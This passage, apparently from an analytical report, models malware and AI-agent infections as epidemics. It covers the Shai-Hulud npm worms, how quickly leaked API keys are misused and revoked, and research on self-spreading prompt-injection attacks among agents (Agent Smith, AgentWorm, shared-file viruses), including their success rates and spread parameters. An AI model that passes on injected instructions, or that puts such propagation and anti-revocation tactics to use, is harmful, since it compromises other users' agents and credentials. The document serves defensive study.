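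GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can also keep some stolen tokens in reserve and use them to launch a new campaign weeks or months later. A model that counts the epidemic as over when the last infected package disappears would treat that campaign as a new introduction, although it grew from an infection that nobody had removed. In September 2025, Eriksen similarly compared the worm to a virus that can lie dormant until one accidental infection restarts the spread.

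Cleaning up after the worm can also restart its spread. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that the security company Sygnia has handled cases in which victims used their own infected packages internally, so restoring a rebuilt system could bring the worm back. A company can therefore revoke every stolen token and still reinfect itself from its own software, whereas patching protected most machines from catching Code Red again.

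The attackers changed the worms' code between waves. The November version could infect up to 100 packages with each stolen token, five times as many as the September version. It could also use credentials stolen from one victim to send out another victim's data. GitHub reads the short interval between the versions as evidence that an organised group was studying the defences.

Some changes in the attacks followed particular defences. GitHub had encouraged developers to replace long-lived tokens with "trusted publishing", in which a project's release process receives a temporary credential for each job. According to Semgrep, a later version of the worm added a way to steal these temporary credentials. In August 2026, the attackers took over a maintainer's GitHub account and released the first 11 infected packages through the projects' own trusted publishing. They used no npm token at that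 stage, so revoking npm tokens could not have prevented those releases.

Semgrep also presents a change in the November worm as a response to two-hour tokens, but GitHub introduced those tokens two weeks after that wave. A difference between two versions of a worm is therefore weak evidence of adaptation unless the defence came first.

The clearest adaptation is to the revocation of stolen credentials. The August worm left a message claiming that blocking a stolen credential would crash customers' live systems, which Elastic regards as an attempt to intimidate developers. Likhith reports that it also installed a program that launched another attack if someone revoked a stolen GitHub token, and advises victims to remove this program before revoking the token. In October's variant, according to Cross, revocation triggered the deletion of the user's files. Victims who know this have a reason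 to delay revocation, which lengthens the infection. A removal rate measured in earlier waves could therefore be too high for the next one, even if defenders were just as skilled.

### Why package counts are poor epidemic data

None of these accounts gives a fitted epidemic model or a reproduction number for any Shai-Hulud wave, though somebody may have published one elsewhere. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* refers to package worms and calculates whether an outbreak would sustain itself, but its numbers come from an invented example about AI agents.

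Fitting a curve to the package counts would not show how fast the worm spreads between victims, because one stolen token can infect hundreds of packages. In the May attack, the count rose from one to 323 in 22 minutes as the worm worked through a list of packages that one token could reach, without needing a second victim. Treating this as exponential growth would wrongly give a doubling time of 2.6 minutes, about one-ninth of Staniford and colleagues' estimate for Code Red.

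Packages also cluster by owner. After its first 11 packages, the August worm infected 433 more, of which 293 (68 per cent) were in just three namespaces (groups of packages under a common name). Two of these namespaces, with 152 packages between them, appear in Likhith's timeline at the same minute and may have shared a token. The worm could therefore have infected far fewer accounts than packages.

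Comparisons between waves have the same problem. November's total was higher than September's, but the limit on packages per token had risen from 20 to 100. The same number of stolen tokens could have produced a much higher total without the worm reaching anyone new.

Counts of versions are another source of confusion. Singapore's cybersecurity agency reported more than 1,300 infected package versions in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (CSA Singapore, 2026). A day earlier, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* had given the figure as packages, about three times the number investigators had found. The two billion installs in the headline of Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) measure the packages' normal popularity, not how many people installed the infected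 versions.

The worms also published stolen data in public repositories (online folders for code), which give another way to count victims. Datadog counted over 14,000 repositories that the November worm created under just over 500 user accounts. It treats the number of accounts as a lower bound on the number of victims, since the worm sometimes published one victim's data through another's account. In August, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 453 repositories under only five accounts. It also detected the worm running in ten separate environments, so the number of accounts did not match the number of infected systems even in this small sample.

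To estimate R, researchers would need to know how many other token thefts each stolen token led to, and when. The registry's records should show which token published each infected version, but researchers would also need the victim's records to identify the package through which the worm stole that token. The link from AsyncAPI to Postman is known because both organisations investigated and published their timelines.

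An average over such links might still mislead, because the packages differ so much in reach. The first 11 in the August wave ranged from 975 to almost 154 million downloads a week. As in the star network described earlier, the size of an outbreak would depend heavily on where it began, and the attackers chose to start with some of the most popular packages in the registry.

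## How fast are stolen keys revoked and abuse detected?

A stolen API key goes through up to four events: it leaks, a thief first misuses it, the owner or provider learns of the problem, and one of them revokes the key or cuts off access. An infection that depends on the key lasts from the first misuse to the revocation or cut-off. Most published figures measure time from the leak instead, or stop at the first misuse, so a forecaster can't use them directly as removal rates.

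### How soon thieves try a leaked key

Researchers measure the time to first misuse with decoy keys, which raise an alarm when anyone uses them. Most published tests use keys for Amazon's cloud, AWS, which sells access to language models among other services.

For Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), the experimenter put a live AWS key in each of 75 code repositories and made them public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The earliest contact came after six minutes. The experimenter, peternovakdev, later said in an online discussion that most first contacts came at around eight minutes. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports an average of 17 minutes and a minimum of nine for keys that its researchers leaked on several public sites. Comparitech's older *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* recorded the first abuse after one minute.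 The tests differ in where the researchers posted the keys and what they counted as use, so these figures don't show that thieves have become slower.

All of these times include the wait until somebody finds the key. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) measured only what happens afterwards, using a decoy AI server that ran for five days in May 2026. In six cases, a key was first used about 30 to 105 seconds after a visitor read it. In a seventh, the delay was 37 minutes, perhaps because the key waited in a queue. In several cases one machine read the key and another used it, and at this speed the handoff must have been automatic.

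According to ai.rud.is (2026), a machine took temporary AWS credentials from a decoy system in August 2026 and tried to call one of Amazon's language models ten seconds after the decoy issued them. It made 19 attempts, and Amazon denied them all. Five days later, a different operator tried stolen decoy credentials from other addresses and queried email and text-message services, not models. Because thieves can use a cloud key for many purposes, the time to first misuse of any kind is only a lower limit on the time to first stolen inference.

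### Testing a key is not yet using it

Many first contacts only check whether a key works. The busiest visitor in the Codatus test did nothing else. When a researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center posted decoy keys on GitHub, alerts arrived within minutes, but almost all came from a single company. Some of the traffic that decoys record may therefore come from security firms looking for leaked keys. Keys the researcher posted elsewhere went untested for days.

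Heavy use of a stolen key can begin long after intruders first try it. In 2024 the security company Permiso leaked a key to an AWS account with working language models. SC Media reports that intruders became active "within minutes", but large-scale use of the models started only about 40 days after the leak, when the account received more than 75,000 prompts. This was one key, so the 40 days may not be typical, but an owner who revoked it after a month would have avoided most of the cost.

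A leaked key can apparently remain usable for years. A customer's post on Google's developer forum, *~$4,368 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a historically-leaked client-side key* (2026), describes a key from 2022 that somebody abused on 27 April 2026. The charges built up in a single day, and Google's automated systems sent the customer an alert. This is one person's account, but it fits the epidemiological pattern of a host that stays susceptible for a long time and then has a short, severe infection.

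In a forecast, these delays are part of the generation interval. That interval would be about a minute if it were based on the decoys' first alarms, but more than a month if Permiso's case were typical. With the longer interval, a loop that grew from one key to the next would take correspondingly longer to double.

Stolen keys can remain usable after the leaked file is taken down. Thieves copied CyberDesserts' keys before the server went offline, and one group of machines was still using a key at least 17 hours afterward. The Codatus experimenter found that hiding a repository again did not help; only replacing the key did. An outbreak count based on exposed files would therefore fall before the number of usable stolen keys did.

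### How automatic revocation works

The fastest published revocation process starts with GitHub, where developers often publish keys by accident. Many companies give their keys a distinctive format, such as a fixed prefix, and GitHub's secret scanning searches public repositories for these formats. If the company that issued a key has joined GitHub's partner programme, GitHub sends the key straight to the company, which decides what to do with it. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 kinds of secret, including five kinds of Anthropic credential that GitHub sends to Anthropic.

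GitHub can also prevent a leak through push protection, which checks new code before GitHub accepts it and blocks the upload if it finds a supported kind of key. In epidemic terms, push protection keeps a host from becoming susceptible, while a partner report shortens how long it stays susceptible.

OpenAI joined the programme in 2021. GitHub (2021) wrote that OpenAI would automatically disable reported keys and notify their owners, and that the whole process "takes just a few seconds". Anthropic joined in August 2024 and also revokes reported keys, according to GitHub (2024). Anthropic's *API key best practices* confirms that deactivation is automatic and that the owner gets an email, but does not say how quickly this happens.

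If the process still takes seconds, it invalidates a key exposed on GitHub before any thief in these tests tried one, so the infection never starts. But GitHub gave that figure in a 2021 description of the service, without a distribution of measured times, and a few failures or delays could matter more than the typical case.

A platform that partners with GitHub may notify a leaked key's owner instead of revoking the key. GitHub (2024) announced that Volcengine, a Chinese cloud platform, would email the owners of leaked keys "without making any changes to the tokens". GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (July 2026) described a new partner's options as revoking a key or notifying its administrators. The same update turned on push protection by default for one kind of Volcengine key, so GitHub now blocks many leaks of those keys.

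GitHub's *Secret protection expands default pattern support* (2025) added formats for Cohere, DeepSeek, Mistral and Google's Gemini models, so GitHub can find leaked keys of these types. A leaked key is revoked quickly only if somebody acts on the finding, and detection by GitHub doesn't show how the issuer responds.

Google runs its own detection and promises "fast-acting leaked key enforcement" for the "auth keys" it has introduced for Gemini, without saying how fast. All three large commercial providers say they act automatically on some leaked keys, but only the 2021 announcement about OpenAI gives a time.

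Keys also leak on ordinary websites, where GitHub's scanners don't look. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a volunteer project that finds these keys and reports them to the issuers. The project was working with Google, OpenAI and Stripe on automated reporting, while Amazon, Microsoft, GitLab and PayPal still required reports by email. The article calls email reporting inefficient but does not measure how much longer a key stays valid when a person has to read an email first.

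### Keys that stay valid for years

Many keys outside the automatic revocation schemes keep working for years. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, scans public code on GitHub and tests whether the credentials it finds still work. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that 64 per cent of the secrets that had been valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70 per cent a year earlier. About one in twelve of the secrets still working had therefore stopped working during that year. At that pace, it would take almost eight more years for half of the remaining secrets to stop working.

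GitGuardian also publishes the share of leaked secrets that are still valid for later years of leaks. The table compares these shares with those predicted by a constant removal rate, chosen to match the 2025 secrets. The calculation assumes that GitGuardian retested all four groups in January 2026 and that leaks were spread evenly over each year.

| Year of leak | Still valid | Prediction from a constant rate |
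|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 77% | 77% |
| 2024 | 70% | 44% |
| 2023 | 66% | 26% |
| 2022 | 64% | 15% |

The SIR model assumes a constant revocation rate, which fits leaked secrets badly. Owners who revoke a leaked secret tend to do it early, and a secret that survives its first months will probably survive for years. A forecaster who observed only recent leaks and assumed a constant rate would expect only about a quarter as many old secrets to remain as actually do.

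For GitGuardian's 2022 group, the median lifetime is over three years, and nobody can calculate the mean yet because most of the secrets are still valid. Automatic revocation lowers the median far more easily than the mean. If providers revoke 95 of every 100 leaked keys within seconds and the other five stay valid as long as the secrets in the 2022 group, the median lifetime is a few seconds. But about three keys in a hundred are still valid after three years, and those alone raise the mean to at least 35 days.

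GitGuardian's percentages, however, cover only secrets that worked when GitGuardian first tested them, so they exclude keys that the issuer had already revoked. In configuration files that connect AI models to outside tools, GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in 2025 but could confirm that only 2,117 (8.8 per cent) worked. The rest included revoked keys, and probably also example keys and kinds of secret that GitGuardian can't test. Applying the 64 per cent to every leaked string would greatly exaggerate the number of usable keys.

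The percentages also pool all kinds of secrets, from database passwords to payment keys, and GitGuardian gives no separate survival curve for AI keys. It found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81 per cent more than in 2024, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese model developer DeepSeek. Some of the growth may reflect better counting, since GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services during the year. If OpenAI and Anthropic revoke reported keys as they say, AI keys on GitHub should be revoked sooner on average than the pooled figures suggest, but there would be large differences between providers.

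A key can also be valid without being infected. Many of the old secrets may belong to forgotten projects that no thief has noticed. Heavy misuse produces a bill, which gives the owner a reason to act, so keys that thieves exploit are probably revoked sooner than keys they leave alone. GitGuardian's figures are therefore better evidence for how long hosts stay susceptible than for how long infections last.

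### Why a warning often isn't enough

GitGuardian sent 2.5 million emails in 2025 to warn developers who had just published a secret. It attributes the weak response mainly to the work of replacing a key. The same key may sit in several programs, automated processes and copies of a server. An owner who revokes it before finding them all will break whatever still uses it, so many teams choose to do nothing.

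A leaked key can keep working for weeks after someone reports it. On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian found a key belonging to xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in a public repository and emailed the employee who had published it. The key still worked nearly two months later, when a security researcher, Philippe Caturegli, found it independently. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that anyone with the key could have queried private models that seemed to have been made for Elon Musk's companies.

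GitGuardian then wrote to xAI's safety address on 30 April. xAI replied 12 hours later, asking GitGuardian to file the report on another website, but revoked the key within a few more hours. The company responded in less than a day, compared with 59 days when the warning went to one employee. xAI owned the key and ran the service it gave access to, so it could revoke the key without another company's help.

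For the registry tokens in the Shai-Hulud outbreaks, detection similarly took hours and revocation took minutes. The xAI case also shows that a warning can reach someone who won't act on it.

### Keys taken from private machines

Public leaks and decoys are good sources of data because researchers know when the exposure began. But an agent in a self-financing loop would more likely take keys from the machines it breaks into, where neither GitHub nor a volunteer scanning websites would see the theft.

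The best sample of such keys comes from the November 2025 wave of Shai-Hulud, which published much of what it stole. GitGuardian reanalysed the data from 6,943 infected machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 (11 per cent) still worked. By GitGuardian's counts, 44 per cent of the machines held more than ten secrets and 6 per cent held over 100, although the text of its report gives the first figure as about 30 per cent. Because the secrets were unevenly distributed, the average number of keys per machine would be a poor guide to what an agent captures from a typical victim.

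Testing the secrets only once cannot show how much longer the 3,760 working ones stayed valid. The test also came after a well-publicised attack, which gave many victims a reason to replace all their secrets. The worm's own repositories made the theft public, a warning that victims would not get from an agent that kept its stolen keys private.

GitGuardian also found 80,000 credentials on privately run code servers and software stores that their owners had left open to the internet. About 10,000 of the credentials worked. Within weeks, owners had closed roughly 18 per cent of the software stores, but in several cases they had not revoked the credentials inside, which remained valid.

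These samples don't settle whether keys stolen from private machines stay valid longer than publicly exposed ones. No scanner reports the private keys to the provider, so they should last longer, but more of them are in daily use, so somebody is more likely to look at the bill. To measure their removal rate, a provider would have to follow a set of accounts from the first fraudulent request to the last. The Google and Anthropic documents described here don't include such a record.

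### Spending limits

A spending limit can stop an infection that nobody has recognised. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced in March 2026 that Google's customers could set a monthly limit for each project. Google's *Billing* also describes limits on a customer's whole account, which start at $250 a month for new paying customers and rise with payment history to $2,000 and then to between $20,000 and $100,000 or more.

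One reported theft shows roughly how fast these limits would act. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites a developer whose stolen key was used to run up $82,000 in charges in 48 hours. If the thief spent at an even rate, the $250 limit would have stopped the charges after nine minutes, the $2,000 limit after 70 minutes and a $20,000 limit after almost 12 hours. The limits take longest to act for customers with the best payment records, because their limits have to be high enough for their legitimate use.

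Google says billing data can arrive about ten minutes late, and spending may pass a project's limit before it does. At the rate in Truffle Security's example, ten minutes would add $285, which is more than the smallest limit but little compared with the largest.

Some customers now pay in advance, and all keys on their account stop working when the balance reaches zero. Automatic top-ups can keep the account running, so Google also lets customers limit those. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes monthly limits for several other services, including the platform companies use for AI agents, but each limit covers only one project and one service.

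A spending limit bounds what an agent can do with one key, however fast the agent works, like the limit on attempts that Sellke and colleagues derived for worms. But a monthly limit only suspends the infection, because Google restores service at the start of the next month. Unless somebody revokes the key before then, the account becomes infected again, which the basic SIR model doesn't allow.

Billing alerts are slower than limits because a person has to see them and respond. CyberDesserts, citing Amazon's documentation, says records of account activity typically arrive 5 to 15 minutes after the event. An alarm based on those records would come too late to stop the first test of a key, but in Permiso's case it would have come weeks before the heavy use.

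Customers sometimes report much longer delays than the ten minutes Google gives. The owner of a small Brazilian tyre shop wrote in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026) that charges of about $14,000 took ten hours to appear in the billing data. This is one victim's account, and it may not contradict Google's figure, which refers to the system that enforces spending limits. But for an owner who has no limit and relies on the bill, the billing delay is the relevant one.

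Late data also make it hard to tell when an infection ended. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in the 20 minutes after they deleted every key. Either the keys kept working for a while or the charges came from earlier use, and we can't tell which from the bill alone.

### What an AI provider can see

A provider can also look at what a customer asks the model to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, which gave 13,873 observations.

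The most common activity was preparation. In 69 per cent of the accounts, the user sought help developing attack tools, mostly malware. Users of only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used the model to move between machines inside a victim's network. An agent that captures new access by itself must take that step, and these accounts scored almost ten points above the average on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale. Because most of the accounts a provider bans do not show this behaviour, which a self-financing loop would need, the provider has some chance of recognising it.

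Risky use seems to be growing. Among the accounts that Anthropic caught, the share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The figures also can't be used to estimate how many accounts Anthropic missed.

The sample also probably contains too many accounts that lasted long enough to do a variety of things. Guru and colleagues chose accounts that they had enough detail about to identify techniques, and they describe these as only a subset of the accounts that Anthropic banned. An account that Anthropic stopped after one or two requests would leave little to classify, and the median account in the sample used 16 techniques. Even if Guru and colleagues had published the accounts' lifetimes, the average would likely overstate how long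 abuse usually lasts.

The analysis does not include the time from an account's first malicious request to its ban, or the share of bans that came from automatic detection. Its breakdowns are by technique, risk and product, and do not separate accounts that attackers opened from accounts they took over. We can infer little about stolen keys from bans on attackers' own accounts, because when a key is stolen, the provider can look for a sudden change in a legitimate customer's use.

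For its most capable models, Anthropic also blocks some requests in real time, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. When a block works, it stops the request before the model helps. But the key stays valid, so in an epidemic model blocking would lower the transmission rate without ending the infection.

Counting suspicious techniques would not separate the worst cases from the rest. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It differed in the software around the model, which let the model carry out one stage after another without waiting for a person. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is developing signals for this kind of autonomous activity, but they don't yet report how quickly or accurately the signals detect it.

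### Who pays for a false alarm?

A provider could cut off stolen keys sooner if it acted on weaker evidence, but it would then cut off more legitimate customers too. One of Google's customers describes being cut off in *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026). The customer had used only ¥9,089 of the ¥20,000 limit, but the service had been rejecting requests for 15 hours, saying the project was over its limit. The post doesn't establish the cause, but a business that had built a product on the service would have lost that product for the same 15 hours.

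Customers can also be charged for abuse that occurs before a control takes effect. PPC Land quotes Google's warning that "users are responsible for overages incurred" during the ten-minute delay. The tyre shop's owner and the customer whose key from 2022 was abused both asked Google to review their charges. Providers may forgive such bills, and they lose business if customers stop trusting them, but in these cases the customers were billed first.

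Deciding to revoke a key automatically is comparatively easy when the key appears on GitHub, because the issuer can check that it is genuine and the public can already read it, which leaves little doubt that it has leaked. Even then, revoking the key may break the owner's own software. Consumer Reports notes that a provider might choose not to invalidate a key at once if a live product depends on it. MaxMind, a company that sells data on internet addresses, notifies the owner first and deactivates the key within seven days, which gives the owner time to replace the key but also gives a thief time to use it.

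Unusual behaviour is harder to judge, because defenders and attackers ask models for many of the same things. Anthropic sends some of these requests through a verification programme for people who do defensive security work. This lets it block more requests without shutting out legitimate researchers, though getting verified takes them some effort.

More keys are at risk when a provider changes the rules for all its customers at once. Truffle Security found nearly 3,000 public Google keys that had gained access to Gemini, although their owners had created them for other services, such as maps. According to the timeline in *Google API keys weren't secrets, but then Gemini changed the rules*, Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025, and Google at first replied that the behaviour was intended. By 12 December, Google had begun to restrict the keys it knew were exposed.

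Rejecting every key of the risky type took much longer than restricting the known leaks, which took three weeks. Google started to refuse unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026, 210 days after the report, and planned to refuse all keys of the older design from September. It gave customers months of notice because software still using an old key would stop working on the day of the change. Restricting only known leaks could avoid disrupting other customers, but it depended on Google finding each exposed key.

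## What have epidemic models of AI agents found?

Since 2024, researchers have applied epidemic models to AI agents, mostly to agents that infect one another through messages and shared files. An agent counts as infected when it takes in instructions or content that it then passes on. Its owner already pays for its inference, so the infection can spread without stealing a key. Defenders end the infection by cleaning the agent's memory or settings rather than by revoking a credential.

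The models need the same inputs as a forecast for stolen keys: the chance of success per contact, the number of contacts and the removal rate. Researchers have measured the chance of success far better than the other two.

### Agent Smith

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated large groups of agents that chatted in pairs. In each round, half the agents asked about a picture from their memory and the other half answered. An agent that saw a specially made picture gave harmful replies, stored the picture, and could later show it to other agents.

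The model is a version of SIS, in which c is the share of agents that carry the picture:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here β is the chance that a carrier who asks a question infects a clean partner, and γ is the chance that a carrier recovers in each round. The infection term contains a 2 because half the agents ask in each round and only askers infect others. R0 is therefore β/(2γ), and above the threshold the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. In the paper's standard example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, so R0 is 4 and three-quarters of the agents end up as carriers.

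A third parameter, α, is the chance that a carrier behaves harmfully in a given round. It does not appear in the threshold, so a defence that suppressed only the harmful replies would not change the spread.

Agents in these simulations recovered by forgetting. Each stored a fixed number of pictures, and new ones pushed out the oldest. In one test with 256 agents, cutting the memory from ten pictures to two lowered the share of agents giving harmful replies in round 16 from 89 to 56 per cent. The infection still reached 90 per cent, about six rounds later.

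In the best-known result, almost all of a million agents became infected within 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's introduction says the outbreak started from a single agent, but the researchers planted the infectious picture in 1,024 agents to save computing time. By their formula, starting from one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds.

Gu and colleagues also compared their equation with a simulation of 16,384 agents, and the curves matched. But they chose the simulation's infection and recovery rates themselves, so the match confirms the algebra without testing whether the equation describes real agents. They left open the question of how to build a practical defence that keeps β at or below 2γ.

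Later experiments tested whether an infection survives many steps from agent to agent. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) passed ideas along chains of up to ten agents whose conversations were wiped between sessions, leaving only their files. It gives the rule that if an infected agent has a chance p of infecting each agent it meets, the idea tends to spread exponentially when agents meet more than 1/p others. With p = 0.25, for example, an agent would have to meet more than four others. This is the condition R > 1, with contacts added up over the whole infection.

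Some of the ideas changed as they spread without becoming less infectious. One began as advocacy for American dominance and turned into concern about the software the agents ran on. The size of such an outbreak depends on whether researchers count only the original idea or anything that still spreads. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

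### The AgentWorm projection

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains the most explicit forecast. The researchers tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that run continuously and talk to one another. The platform has about 40,000 active instances by its own count. The attack's success rate was 63 per cent across 2,250 trials on a private network, ranging from 40 per cent against agents running the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent against those running Minimax-M2.5.

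Zhang and colleagues then put these success rates into an SIS model of all 40,000 instances. They assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per "interaction cycle" and that operators clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle. Let a be the number of new infections that one infected agent causes per cycle while almost everyone is susceptible, so a = 5 × success rate. With γ for the share cleaned per cycle, the paper's formulas are

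transmission rate = ln(1 + a)

removal rate = −ln(1 − γ)

R0 = transmission rate ÷ removal rate

long-run infected share = 1 − 1/R0

The logarithms convert changes per cycle into continuous rates. Without cleaning, one infected agent becomes 1 + a infected agents after a cycle. Cleaning leaves a fraction 1 − γ of them infected.

For Minimax, a is 5 × 0.84 = 4.2, so the transmission rate is ln 5.2, or 1.65. The removal rate is −ln 0.95, or 0.051. R0 is therefore 32, and 97 per cent of agents are infected in the long run. For Kimi, a is 2, the transmission rate is ln 3, or 1.10, and R0 is 21, so 95 per cent are infected in the long run. Roughly halving the success rate therefore lowers the infected share by only two percentage points.

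The paper also labels a "R0", giving values of 4.20 and 2.00. But a is the number of new infections each infected agent causes per cycle, whereas R0 is the number it causes over the whole infection, which lasts about 20 cycles on average when operators clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle. This matters because the paper states that any R0 above 1 guarantees an outbreak. If each agent contacted only one other per cycle, a would be 0.63 at the average success rate. That is below 1, but by the paper's formulas about 90 per cent of agents would still end up infected with 5 per cent cleaning.

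The projected speed of infection is also inconsistent. In one passage, a population of Minimax agents is almost entirely infected after about five cycles, and in another this takes seven to eight. One infected agent can lead to at most 5.2⁵, or about 3,800, infections in five cycles, less than a tenth of the population. The formulas give 63 per cent infected after seven cycles and 87 per cent after eight, so the second estimate is more plausible.

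### Can cleanup alone stop the spread?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleanup alone cannot prevent the infection from taking over the platform. They base this on a scenario in which operators clean half of all infected agents each cycle, and 37 to 58 per cent of agents are still infected in the long run.

By the same formulas, however, the infection dies out if operators clean a large enough share. The threshold is γ = a/(1 + a), where the transmission and removal rates are equal. The table applies the formulas to all five models.

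| Model | Success rate | R0 at 5% cleaning | Infected at 5% cleaning | Infected at 50% cleaning | Cleaning needed to stop spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 32 | 97% | 58% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 31 | 97% | 56% | 80% |
| GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 26 | 96% | 48% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 21 | 95% | 37% | 67% |

In the paper's own graph, cleanup stops the outbreak when each infected agent contacts one other per cycle and half the infected agents are cleaned per cycle. The projection therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that this rate of cleaning isn't enough when each infected agent contacts five others.

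Even the thresholds in the table depend on the order of events within a cycle. In the continuous formulas, operators can clean an agent before it has made all its contacts. If every infected agent instead contacts all five others before anyone can clean it, it infects at least two of them on average. The outbreak then grows even if operators clean every agent at the end of its first cycle. With that timing, the paper's conclusion would be correct for all five models.

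A forecaster would need to know how long a cycle lasts to choose between these cases, but the paper gives no length in hours or days. By the continuous formulas, the spread stops when the average infection lasts less than 0.6 cycles for Minimax or 0.9 for Kimi. Operators would therefore have to clean agents within 36 to 55 minutes on average if a cycle is an hour, or within 15 to 22 hours if it is a day. The paper calls 50 per cent cleaning per cycle an extreme assumption, but nobody can judge that without knowing how long a cycle is.

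The measured success rates may be the wrong input for the model, because they require a step that the infection doesn't need in order to spread. A trial counted as a success only if the infection persisted, carried out a test action and then passed itself on. When the researchers blocked the action, the success rate fell to zero, but the agent still passed on the infection in 70 per cent of trials. Given a success rate of zero, the model would predict no outbreak.

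Without the block, the infection spread in 55 to 95 per cent of trials, depending on the model. Using these figures raises the cleaning needed to between 73 and 83 per cent. But each trial allowed up to three attempts, and first attempts succeeded only 22 to 62 per cent of the time. Using the first-attempt rates would lower the cleaning needed to between 52 and 76 per cent.

No measurement supports the 5 per cent cleaning rate. In 90 tests, no agent removed the infection by itself over five restarts, so the rate represents only human intervention, which the researchers did not observe. They expect real outbreaks to be slower than their tests suggest, because busy channels dilute the messages, people may notice them and some owners change the default settings.

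Zhang and colleagues recommend sandbox isolation, which runs an agent's tools in a temporary environment so that changes to the agent's settings disappear afterwards. It stopped every attack they tried. None of the 82 public configuration files they could read enabled it, although only 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments.

Isolation acts like vaccination, so infection also dies out once enough agents are isolated. Faster cleanup greatly reduces the share of agents that need this stronger defence. By the paper's formulas, operators who clean only 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle would need to isolate 97 to 99 per cent of all agents, while those who clean half would need to isolate 50 to 76 per cent.

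### Spread through shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) estimated R in simulations by tracing who infected whom. Each simulated person had an assistant with its own lasting memory. The assistants could not message one another, but people exchanged files that their assistants read and wrote. An infected file could infect the assistant that read it, and that assistant could then write more infected files.

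The estimates of R come from three groups of 30 assistants, and each group was run once with each of four language models. Every run began with three infected files and lasted between 51 and 55 time steps. The table shows the average number of others infected by assistants that caught the infection early or later in the run.

| Model | Assistants infected by step 15 | Early R | R for steps 16–30 |
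|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

With so few early infections, one assistant can noticeably change a model's early R. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early R would be 1.4 instead of 2.1. The differences in early R are therefore weak evidence that some models spread the infection faster than others.

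Any outbreak in a small group would also produce an early R above 1 and a later R below 1, because the average R over a whole run cannot exceed 1. The same limit applies to the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues.

Nobody cleaned any assistants during the runs, and the infection did not measurably fade from the assistants' memories over 15 steps. The early R therefore counts infections until the run ended or clean assistants became scarce. It does not measure how the infection would fare against defenders.

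The recorded timing roughly indicates how quickly defenders would have to act. The median generation interval was ten steps, so about half of all transmissions happened more than ten steps after the source became infected. Ending every infection at ten steps would have prevented roughly those transmissions and lowered the average early R from 1.7 to about 0.8. But the steps have no fixed length in real time, and the interval mostly reflects how often the simulation gave each assistant something to do.

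Defenders would have to remove the infected files an assistant had written as well as clean its memory, because the files would stay in circulation. In one run, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps. Including the infections those assistants caused, it led to 22 of the run's 30 infections. npm similarly had to take down infected packages as well as revoke stolen tokens.

Transmission was very uneven. Across all 12 runs, 53 per cent of infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of transmissions. Assistants infected late had little time to spread the infection, but even among those infected by step 30, 43 per cent infected no others.

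Uneven transmission makes a new infection more likely to die out by chance. In a branching process with R = 1.66, the average for all four models, an outbreak from one infection fails about a third of the time if the assistants differ only by chance. It fails almost two-thirds of the time with the unevenness that the researchers fitted to all infections. The second estimate is probably too high, because the fit includes assistants infected near the end, which had less opportunity to infect others. All 12 runs produced outbreaks, though each run had three chances to start one.

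The number of infections rose roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two steps, which the paper attributes to a shortage of contacts. In a separate set of 36 smaller groups, an assistant that read an infected file became infected 69 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but only 18 to 55 per cent of the files that clean assistants read were infected. The small size of the groups may also have contributed to the linear growth, as it did in the 33-host network, since growing from three infections to 30 takes little more than three doublings.

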